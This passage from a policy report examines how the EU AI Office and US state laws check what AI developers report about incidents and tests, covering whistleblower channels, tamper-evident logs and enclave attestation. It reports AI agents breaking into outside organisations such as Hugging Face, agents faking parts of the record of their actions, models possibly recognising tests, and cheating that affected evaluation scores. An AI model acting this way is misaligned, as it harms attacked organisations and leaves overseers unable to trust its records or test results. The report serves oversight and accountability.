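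Virkkunen said the Commission had to ask because it had received incident reports but had no overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A company can't list an incident it hasn't found, even under threat of a fine, but being asked may make it search more thoroughly. The Commission can also look for omissions by comparing the company's list with press reports and METR's findings.

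The Commission received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek, 18 days after it sent the questions.

### The planned proceedings

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson did not confirm this, saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. At that point the Commission hadn't announced any proceedings or imposed any fine.

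Bloomberg's sources also said that, despite the exemption for research, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that arise from a model's development, so the Commission could make this argument without proving that each break-in was a "serious incident". It would still have to show that the Act covers the models involved, which is easier for GPT-5.6 Sol than for OpenAI's unreleased model.

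The timing of the attack could also make it harder to fine OpenAI. Its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission couldn't yet impose fines. OpenAI could argue that it can't be fined for conduct before 2 August, when the Commission gained that power. The Commission could answer that the duty was already in force, or focus on failings that continued after that date. A fine for a false reply in November wouldn't face this objection, because the Commission could impose fines by then.

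Opening proceedings would start the formal route towards a fine. It wouldn't give the Commission new ways to gather evidence, because the Commission may use its investigative powers beforehand. If the Commission then found no grounds for a fine, it would have to close the case with a decision. It could reopen the case if that decision rested on incomplete or misleading information.

### Staff and expertise

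All these powers depend on staff who can ask precise questions and recognise a poor answer. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the Office's evaluation unit at 36 people in July. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports a combined 71 people in two units, one for regulation and compliance and one for the risks of the most advanced models.

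The Office also has outside help. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, advises it on testing and evaluating models, and the scientific panel held its first meeting in the summer.

Critics consider this too little. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which Pour Demain, a policy organisation, found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In November, Pour Demain, other groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk, they argued that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves,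 and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about things such as compute use and test results. They also want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

The Commission responds that it is recruiting. It expects about 40 more posts in the two units during 2027, which would bring their staff to roughly 111 if nobody left. That is well short of 160, although the two figures may not cover the same work.

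A comparison with outside evaluators suggests that the critics are right about the scale of the task. Judging by Apollo's team at OpenAI, auditing five developers on the Code's four main risks would take about 40 people a full year. The evaluation unit has 36 people, who presumably also have other duties.

Unlike outside evaluators, the Office can make a company assemble the records and answer for their accuracy. With panel members and other appointed experts, it can probably pursue a few serious cases properly. But developers know that it can't retest every important result in every Model Report.

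Politics may also affect how far the Commission goes. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg reports that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase the tension.

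## Evidence that does not come through the developer's reports

In November 2026, Henna Virkkunen said that the Commission sometimes learns of AI incidents from the press. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* quotes her as adding that companies, not only OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes seem unaware of what their own agents are doing. She didn't name the incidents the Commission had learned of this way. They probably didn't include the break-ins disclosed in July, since officials quoted by Reuters said both companies had told the Commission before going public. The RubyGems case is more likely to be one of them, because outside researchers published the allegations and OpenAI had filed no formal report a week later.

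A second source is most useful for finding what a report leaves out. Officials can check a reported test score by demanding the records and repeating the test, but they can't learn from a developer's report about an incident the developer overlooked.

Comparing two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many incidents both have missed. Suppose a developer reports 12 incidents in a year and outsiders independently find five, four of which are on the developer's list. The developer seems to catch about four in five, which suggests a total of 15 (12 × 5 ÷ 4). Thirteen are known, so about two are on neither list. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. That is doubtful here because large, conspicuous incidents tend to appear on both, so the true total is probably above 15.

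### Employees

Staff know things that leave no trace outside the company, such as whether someone ignored an alert or dropped an unwelcome result from a Model Report. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to a model provider report violations to the AI Office. They can write in any EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous, and the Office can send them follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

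The Office launched the tool in November 2025. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's (AIWI) *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), three dedicated staff members receive all reports, and the Office promises to acknowledge each one within seven days. It needs the whistleblower's consent before it gives identifying details to third parties. AIWI supports insiders at AI companies and had some input into the tool's policies. It likes the design but says it can't verify the protections in practice.

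An anonymous tip is weak evidence by itself, but officials can use it to decide which records to demand. For example, if an engineer reports that colleagues exchanged messages about a monitoring alert on a particular evening, the Commission can demand those messages from the company.

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has explicitly protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. Article 87 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, extends the EU's general whistleblower law to them. That law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), covers employees, the self-employed, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and former staff, as well as people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. An employee of an outside testing firm might therefore be protected, even though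 Article 91 gives the Commission no power to demand documents from the firm.

Whistleblowers need only reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true. The Directive bans retaliation such as dismissal, demotion, a bad reference or blacklisting. If employees show that they made a report and then suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation and the employer must prove that it had good reasons for its actions. A confidentiality agreement can't make a report unlawful if the employee reasonably thought the report was necessary to reveal a breach, and no contract can waive these rights. But the Directive does not override legal professional privilege, so an employee who hands over a company lawyer's advice about an incident may be unprotected.

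The biggest gap is geographical. Koivula and Koch explain in a guide for potential whistleblowers that protection depends on a work relationship governed by EU law. Someone in San Francisco with an EU employment contract is covered, but a colleague there with an American contract normally isn't, although both can use the tool. Most witnesses to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic probably work in the United States, so the EU can offer them confidentiality but not job protection. American law may help some of them. AIWI notes that the US financial regulator, the SEC, may protect insiders whose information shows that a company materially misled its shareholders, and Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* describes protections for certain employees in California.

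It is also unclear whether the Directive protects an employee who reports a risk that arises only from a company's internal use of a model, and Koivula and Koch leave the question open. The uncertainty resembles the dispute over whether the Act covers tests before release. The employee may be protected either way, because the Directive requires only a reasonable belief that the matter falls within its scope, and that belief is easy to defend while lawyers disagree.

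An employee who immediately reported OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026 would have done so five weeks before the explicit protection began. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that confidentiality was the main safeguard until then, although other EU rules, such as those on product safety or information security, already protected some reports. Protection also depends on the national laws that implement the Directive, and Koivula and Koch cite a 2024 Commission report that found shortcomings in several countries' rules on scope and retaliation.

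Even with legal protection, an employee may reasonably stay silent. If only six people have seen a document, sending it to the Office narrows the suspects to six. Talking to an embedded evaluator is less formal but may not be protected. The Directive covers reports to the company, reports to an authority and certain public disclosures, and a conversation with an evaluator doesn't clearly count as any of these. Developers could fix this by formally appointing their evaluators to run the internal reporting channel, since the Directive lets a company use an outside party for that.

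### Companies that build on a model

A company whose product runs on another company's model may see thousands of real conversations a day. It can notice that the model behaves differently after an update, or that a safeguard described in the documentation doesn't work. It can also keep its own logs of what it sent and received, which the model's developer doesn't control. But it sees almost nothing of the developer's security or internal tests.

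Article 89(2) of the Act gives downstream providers a right to complain about breaches of Articles 53 to 55. Under the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a complainant must explain why it qualifies, give reasons and sign the form, and it can't stay anonymous. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* adds that the Commission keeps personal data from a complaint for ten years after closing the file, and that the accused company can get access to the file to defend itself. A start-up that complains would be accusing a supplier it depends on, under its own name, so it is more likely to complain once it has decided to switch to another model.

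Employees of a company that deals with a model's developer may be able to report more safely than the company itself. The Directive covers reports of breaches in another organisation with which a person has contact through work, arguably including reports by an engineer who deals with the developer. It treats the early cancellation of a contract for goods or services as retaliation and, where relevant, also protects the company the whistleblower works for. A complaint by the company itself doesn't carry this protection, because the Directive defines a reporting person as a human being. An engineer's anonymous report might therefore expose the company to less risk than its own signed complaint, provided that the Office accepts the engineer as professionally connected to the developer.

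The third channel, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, is open to any individual or organisation but excludes the duties of model providers.

| Channel | Who may use it | Does it cover Articles 53 to 55? | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to a provider | Yes | Yes |
| Downstream complaints | Companies that build AI systems on a model | Yes | No |
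| General complaint tool | Anyone | No, only the rules for AI systems that the Office alone supervises | No |

A company attacked by a model it has never used therefore has no dedicated channel for complaining that the developer broke Article 55, and neither do most independent researchers. They can still contact the Office, but no procedure requires it to answer them.

### Victims

The Hugging Face attack is the clearest case of outside evidence arriving before the developer's account. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI recognised its own agents as the attackers. If the Commission had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether its models had attacked another company, OpenAI could truthfully have said it knew of none.

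A victim's records can show when an intruder arrived, which machines it entered and what it copied. The developer doesn't control those records, so the victim can find evidence in them that the developer overlooked. But they may not identify the model, as with Hugging Face, and only the developer's records can show what the agents had been told to do.

Victims are less certain to detect an intrusion than this case suggests, since at least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security specialists, but a small business may be unable to recognise an intrusion, let alone attribute it to an AI model.

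A victim that does notice also has reasons to keep quiet. Publicity can frighten customers or invite lawsuits, and the victim may gain more from a private settlement with the developer than from going to a regulator. Investigators might also want to see parts of the victim's systems that it would rather keep private. These deterrents are weaker once somebody else has published the story, which is one reason press coverage can bring out more evidence.

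### Researchers and journalists

Researchers can repeat tests on released models and search public sites such as code repositories and forums for traces of agents. The RubyGems allegations came about four months after the activity, but before any formal report from OpenAI.

Evidence from outside the developer tends to show what happened in public better than it shows intent. A registry's records may show that software requested certain files, but not whether the agent was probing for a flaw or fetching a package. OpenAI and the researchers disagreed about this, and only the agents' transcripts could do much to settle it.

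Researchers may also worry that a developer will close their accounts or sue. The Code's signatories promise not to retaliate against evaluators they give access to under Measure 3.5, so an uninvited researcher can't count on that protection. A researcher without a complaint channel can publish the findings, or take them to the scientific panel and hope it sends the Office an alert.

Journalists can reach people who would never contact a regulator, and they can also question regulators. In response to a journalist's question, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems. Press reports can therefore expose gaps in the reporting system as well as incidents.

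Employees take a greater legal risk when they talk to the press. The Directive normally protects people who go public if they first reported to an authority and saw no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. They may go public at once if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger, or that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or be unlikely to succeed, for example because someone may destroy the evidence. Some countries have separate rules for disclosures to journalists. Employees who are unsure which rules apply may decide it is safer to say nothing.

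The Commission can't treat press reports as settled fact either. For example, accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported its agents' use of a German-language website. Officials should be able to resolve that from their own files, but they would have to investigate a new allegation before relying on it.

### Logs that are hard to rewrite

All these sources depend on someone noticing a problem and being willing to speak up. Technical methods instead make the developer's own records harder to falsify.

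The simplest evidence of this kind is a tamper-evident log. Each time a test starts, the system adds an entry with details such as the time and the model. It then calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint, from the new entry and the previous fingerprint. The developer regularly sends the latest fingerprint to the AI Office. If the developer later alters or deletes an old entry, every fingerprint from that point on changes and the log no longer matches the Office's records.

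A fingerprint made with SHA-256, a common hash function, takes up 32 bytes, so a year of daily fingerprints would fill less than 12 kilobytes. They would reveal practically nothing about the tests. The Commission's powers do not explicitly include ordering a developer to preserve its logs. Sealing the logs this way would help make up for that by making any deletion visible, though it could not prevent it.

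Web browsers already rely on similar public logs to expose fraudulent website certificates, so the basic technique is mature. It protects an entry only once the fingerprint has left the company. A developer that sends a fingerprint each evening can therefore rewrite the day's events until then. The technique also does not stop anyone from writing a false entry. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face attack had faked parts of the record of their actions. If such an agent can write to the log, the system will preserve any false entries the agent makes.

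### A test inside sealed hardware

With hardware attestation, a processor certifies which software it ran. This could let a developer prove that a particular model took a particular test and got the reported score. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a working prototype for cases where the developer won't reveal its weights and the auditor won't reveal its questions.

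They used a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a sealed part of a computer with encrypted memory that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The procedure works like this:

1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement that identifies the image and the key.
2. The developer and the auditor check the signature and compare the image with the published one. The developer then encrypts the model for that enclave, and the auditor does the same with the test.
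3. The enclave decrypts both, calculates their fingerprints and runs the test in a sandbox.
4. The chip signs a second statement, which ties the fingerprints of the model and the test to the score. The enclave publishes this statement in a public log.
5. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave checks that its fingerprint matches the audited one and refuses to run it if it doesn't. The customer receives a signed statement along with the answer.

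The last step shows that the model on sale is the one that was tested, which outside evaluators often have trouble confirming. It could also catch honest mistakes, such as a company releasing the wrong version.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this on Amazon's cloud with Llama 3.1, a downloadable model with 8 billion parameters. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. The model had to run on ordinary processors and be compressed to fit into the enclave. For comparison, they also ran the compressed model without an enclave, and the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that normally runs such models.

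| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares only the ordinary processor with the GPU, and the enclave roughly doubles the cost again. The delay is a bigger problem than the cost. At these rates, a test of 10 million tokens would cost $580 instead of $12, which a large developer could easily afford, but it would take one enclave 63 days instead of 14 hours. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in protection could cut the overhead to about five times.

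Compression is a further drawback because the developer would be certifying the score of a slightly different model, which here gave fewer correct answers. The prototype can certify that the compressed version came from the original, but someone still has to judge whether its score fairly reflects what the original can do. With suitable GPUs, a small model would not need to be compressed. Frontier models need many GPUs at once, and Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the protection did not extend across several GPUs.

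Everyone also has to trust the maker of the hardware, in this case Amazon. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such enclaves. Running the test on several manufacturers' hardware would make a false result less likely, but a thief could then steal the weights by breaking into any one of the enclaves.

The secrecy that makes the method attractive to developers also makes it less useful to a regulator. The enclave releases only a single overall result, without the random samples that the Code requires. The auditor could presumably write test code that also releases a few samples, if the developer agreed. The chip also doesn't check the quality of the test, so it would certify a low score from a badly designed test just as it would one from a careful attempt to bring out everything the model can do.

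### Proofs without trusted hardware

A cryptographic proof could remove the need to trust a hardware maker. The developer publishes a fingerprint of its secret weights, runs the model, and produces a mathematical proof that weights with that fingerprint gave a particular output for a particular input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. Schnabl and colleagues cite a system that does this, but describe it as orders of magnitude slower than their own method, which is already far slower than an ordinary GPU. That makes it too slow for now for a long test of a frontier model.

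Attestation is closer to practical use. Cloud companies already sell the necessary hardware, and Schnabl and colleagues compare their design's openness with that of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, whose software outsiders can inspect. But using attestation to certify AI safety tests is still experimental. The prototype ran short questions and answers, which are much easier to run inside an enclave than a hacking test in which hundreds of agents use tools for hours.

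None of these methods shows that the developer recorded everything. A developer could run a test ten times, keep nine results out of the public log and report the tenth with a valid signature. A tamper-evident log would have preserved the transcripts of Anthropic's January incident, but it wouldn't have made the company include them in its first search. A log also doesn't record models run on machines that aren't connected to it.

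A partial remedy is for the software that allocates computing time to write the log entries automatically, so that nobody can start a run without leaving a record. The Office would still need to know that there are no other machines, and an employee could tell it if there were.

A victim's records could provide another check. Suppose a software registry's servers show an intrusion at 3 a.m. on 14 May from an address that belongs to a developer. The Office could demand the developer's log for that hour and compare it with the fingerprint the Office received the next evening. If the log contains the run, officials can identify the model involved and ask for its transcript. If the log matches the fingerprint but doesn't contain the run, the developer is running models that its log doesn't capture.

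## How US state laws and other industries check what companies report

Most of the leading developers that report to the AI Office are American and also have legal duties in the US. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so the binding rules come from three states. California's law has applied since January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The laws can be compared by what a company must report, who checks it, what the checker can see, who pays the checker, and what happens after a false report.

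### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect unreleased weights and use outside assessors. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

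The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report if it contains this information.

SB 53 also requires the developer to comply with its own framework. A company that promises to test every model for hacking skills and then skips the test has broken the law, and outsiders can look for such breaches because the framework is public. They could hardly do so with a Framework that only the AI Office had read. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3 Codex. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that this was "especially embarrassing" because the law demands so little. A company has to follow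 a safety plan it chose itself and be honest about it. The state's Attorney General did not confirm an investigation.

Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. This includes models that a company uses in-house and may never release, for which the reach of the EU's AI Act is most disputed. But Cal OES doesn't get the full assessment, and SB 53 gives it no right to test the model.

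SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. The ban extends beyond official filings, so it could apply to a blog post. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The Commission, by contrast, can fine a company for a wrong answer given through negligence, but only if the company was replying to a formal request.

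The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005% of a year's revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% in the EU. If a false statement earned the company an extra $20 million, lying would still be profitable after a single penalty, even if exposure were certain. The penalty clause also names only large developers, so a smaller developer that concealed an incident would apparently face no penalty under it.

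### The attack that California's law didn't cover

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition is narrow:

- theft of model weights, or tampering with them, counts only if it leads to death or injury;
- loss of control of a model counts only on the same condition;
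- harm from a catastrophic risk counts, but the law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident;
- deception by a model counts if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Under the broad reading of the EU's Code, OpenAI had five days to report the same attack.

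The fourth item leaves some room for argument. After the hearing, METR published its finding that some of OpenAI's agents had faked parts of the record of their actions. SB 53 excludes deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not whether agents would deceive the company. It would be harder to show that the fakes METR found, which were small experiments, materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

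Legislators narrowed the definition through amendments. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the amendments restricted several incident categories to cases of actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. According to an earlier Assembly analysis, a previous version would also have required annual outside audits from 2030.

SB 53 lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to Cal OES, a right that outsiders lack in the EU. The victim of an attack can therefore officially report it even if they have never used the model. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

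### Who checks in California

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while letting the government verify their claims. It also acknowledges that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and better information on serious incidents. At present, Cal OES has the companies' filings but no right to enter their offices, question their staff or test their models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warned that, without strong third-party checks, the state might enforce the law only in egregious cases. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with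 SB 53".

Lawsuits may produce more evidence than the filings do. In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. The suit allows him to seek internal documents that SB 53 doesn't require a company to submit.

California is also preparing for outside checks. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026), a state agency must publish criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and finish the main work on the register by 1 December 2027. Neither law requires a developer to hire a verifier.

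A panel of experts convened by Newsom recommended making independent testing compulsory, cutting the 15-day deadline to 48 hours and letting the state revoke an auditor's licence, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel also wants California to consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer choose who tests them. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. Assigning the work would relieve much of that pressure. The recommendations would take effect only if the legislature turned them into law.

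OpenAI opposed an earlier, stricter California bill but now supports strengthening SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security. That would address the failure behind the Hugging Face attack, but a duty to monitor doesn't by itself require a company to report what it finds.

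### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires the same framework and transparency report as SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Its definition of a critical safety incident, quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, also closely follows California's. Developers must report these incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). New York will therefore learn sooner about the same narrow set of incidents, but an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably fall outside its law too.

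New York goes further than California in setting up a supervisor. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers, will administer the Act and can issue rules. Large developers must register and pay assessments to help fund the regime, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The companies help pay for the office but don't choose it, so it doesn't risk losing their business.

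Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Large frontier developers must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they qualify as one, whichever is later. The auditor examines whether the company has complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to a summary of the law by the technology supplier Carahsoft. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026).

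A compliance audit can show whether a developer ran the tests it promised, which outsiders cannot learn from a published framework. But a developer whose tests were too easy could pass the audit and still underestimate the model.

These laws may not last in their present form. The privacy association IAPP reports that the federal government has tried to limit state AI laws through an executive order that relies on lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

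### The White House accord

At federal level, the main commitment is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

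1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave during training and use, and ensures that they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
4. A committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

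Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method. Two companies could both keep the promise and still produce audits that nobody could compare. The four layers also end at the company's board and do not include a report to a government agency or the public.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements. A company that broke its promise could still face legal trouble for misrepresenting what it had done. For example, a developer that falsely claimed an auditor had approved its controls on biological weapons could violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

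### The regimes side by side

| | EU | California | New York, from 2027 | Illinois, from 2027 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the company reports** | Serious incidents; signatories of the Code also send Frameworks and Model Reports | Public frameworks and transparency reports; incidents and internal-use summaries to the state | Much the same as California, plus registration | Much the same as California, plus an audit report from 2028 | Nothing to the government |
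| **First incident report** | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | None |
| **Who checks** | AI Office; outside evaluators in some cases | Cal OES reviews incident reports; the Attorney General can sue | Office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | Independent auditor from 2028; Attorney General | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee |
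| **What the checker can see** | Documents and models, including weights, on demand | The filings; more in a lawsuit | The filings, and whatever the office's rules add | Records covered by the law's rules on audit access | Whatever the company and its auditor agree |
| **Who pays the checker** | The EU budget; developers may pay evaluators | The state | Developers, through assessments | Developers hire the auditor and pay assessments to the state | Presumably the company |
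| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | None |

The EU has the strongest powers and the largest fines, but publishes the least. California requires companies to publish much more, but has few ways to check what they publish. Illinois will require a yearly check inside each company, by someone the company chooses.

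### Comparing one developer's filings

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as versions of one template. A developer can therefore probably use the same framework in all three states. Comparing what it submits in each state would be easy but not very informative, because the documents would contain the same evidence.

The AI Office could, without anyone's permission, compare a developer's American publications with its confidential Model Report. Some details ought to match, such as the release date, the results of the same tests and the names of outside evaluators. If a developer credits an outside group with testing a model for cyber risk in its transparency report, but claims in its Model Report that it couldn't find a qualified evaluator, at least one of the documents needs correcting.

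American officials can't do the same, because EU confidentiality rules protect the Model Report. The Office doesn't automatically receive California's confidential filings either. SB 53 lets the state pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign regulators. The law has no such provision for the internal-use summaries. The simplest solution may be for the Office to ask the developer for copies. Article 91 lets the Commission request any additional information it needs to assess compliance, which could include what the company sent to California.

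Many discrepancies between a developer's California and EU filings would be innocent. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold and below California's. The EU's Code requires companies to consider large-scale manipulation, which isn't among the catastrophic risks that SB 53 defines. A developer could truthfully tell Cal OES that it had no critical safety incidents and tell the AI Office that it had four serious incidents. Officials would have to translate both filings into the same terms before treating a difference as a sign of dishonesty.

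Even if all the filings agreed, an incident that the company had missed would be missing from every one of them.

### Auditors that platforms choose and pay

Annual audits of frontier developers haven't started, but the EU already requires them of the largest online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act of 2022, each platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. To keep the auditor independent, the Act bars it from auditing a platform to which it sold related services in the previous 12 months, accepting a fee that depends on the result, or auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The auditor gives a separate verdict on each duty, and the platform must publish the report and explain what it will do about any shortcomings.

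The first reports came out in late 2024, many of them from the big accounting firms. Several of the largest platforms received negative verdicts on some of their duties, so paying for a report evidently doesn't guarantee a favorable one.

Researchers and civil society groups complained instead that the audits were least informative on the most important duties. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to reduce systemic risks, such as harm to children or to public debate, but doesn't specify how much reduction is enough. Auditors therefore relied heavily on definitions and benchmarks the platforms supplied. In some cases they also gave no verdict on the most contested duties, which the Commission was already investigating.

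The same thing could easily happen in Illinois. An auditor who checks a developer against its own framework takes the developer's risk thresholds as given, and can more easily pass a developer whose thresholds are vague. Restrictions on fees and conflicts of interest don't solve this, because the auditor still needs a standard that the developer didn't write.

AI developers are harder to audit than platforms in one respect. An auditor can learn a lot from a sample of the millions of similar decisions a platform makes about users' posts, but a developer's most important claims concern rare events, unreleased models and attacks that may never have been attempted. Accounting firms know how to check whether staff follow a procedure, but few of their employees could judge whether a test revealed everything a model can do.

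### Cars that recognised the test

An independent tester can still get the wrong answer if the product behaves differently during the test. Before 2015, car manufacturers could choose which country's authority approved a new model for sale in the EU, and they commonly paid the laboratory that ran the tests. The emissions test was a fixed sequence of speeds on a set of rollers. Volkswagen's software detected the sequence from clues such as steering wheel position, and ran the exhaust controls properly only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

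The evidence against Volkswagen came from outside the approval system. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on ordinary roads, in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. Their report, published in May 2014, showed that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It confessed in September 2015, after American regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models.

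The EU then required new types of car to pass a road test as well as the laboratory test, starting in 2017. At first, cars could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, so a diesel car could emit 168 milligrams per kilometre instead of 80. Since September 2020, national authorities have also had to check vehicles already on the market. They must carry out at least one check for every 40,000 new registrations in the previous year, or at least 75 in a country with three million registrations. The Commission can also test vehicles itself and fine a manufacturer up to EUR 30,000 per vehicle.

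The Commission has a comparable power to test AI models, and it should sometimes do so without warning. Officials could open an ordinary paid account and compare the model's answers with those it gives during an announced evaluation. This would help show whether the company had supplied a special version for the test.

This would help less if the model itself recognised tests. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the rule that detected the test, so investigators could look for it in the software. A model can learn to detect tests during training without anyone intending it, and nobody can simply read the rule in its weights. A road test works because it checks the car in normal use. The equivalent for a model that might help to build a biological weapon would be to let someone try to build one with it. Testers therefore have to use substitutes, and the model may recognise that they are substitutes.

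Car regulators also have an agreed unit and a legal limit. If a car emits twice the permitted amount under the prescribed conditions, the authority has strong evidence of a breach. AI has no such unit for dangerous abilities. METR's results for the same runs of GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. If the Commission measured twice the score that a developer had reported, the two sides could argue about the method for months.

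### Nuclear inspectors and the sites Iraq hid
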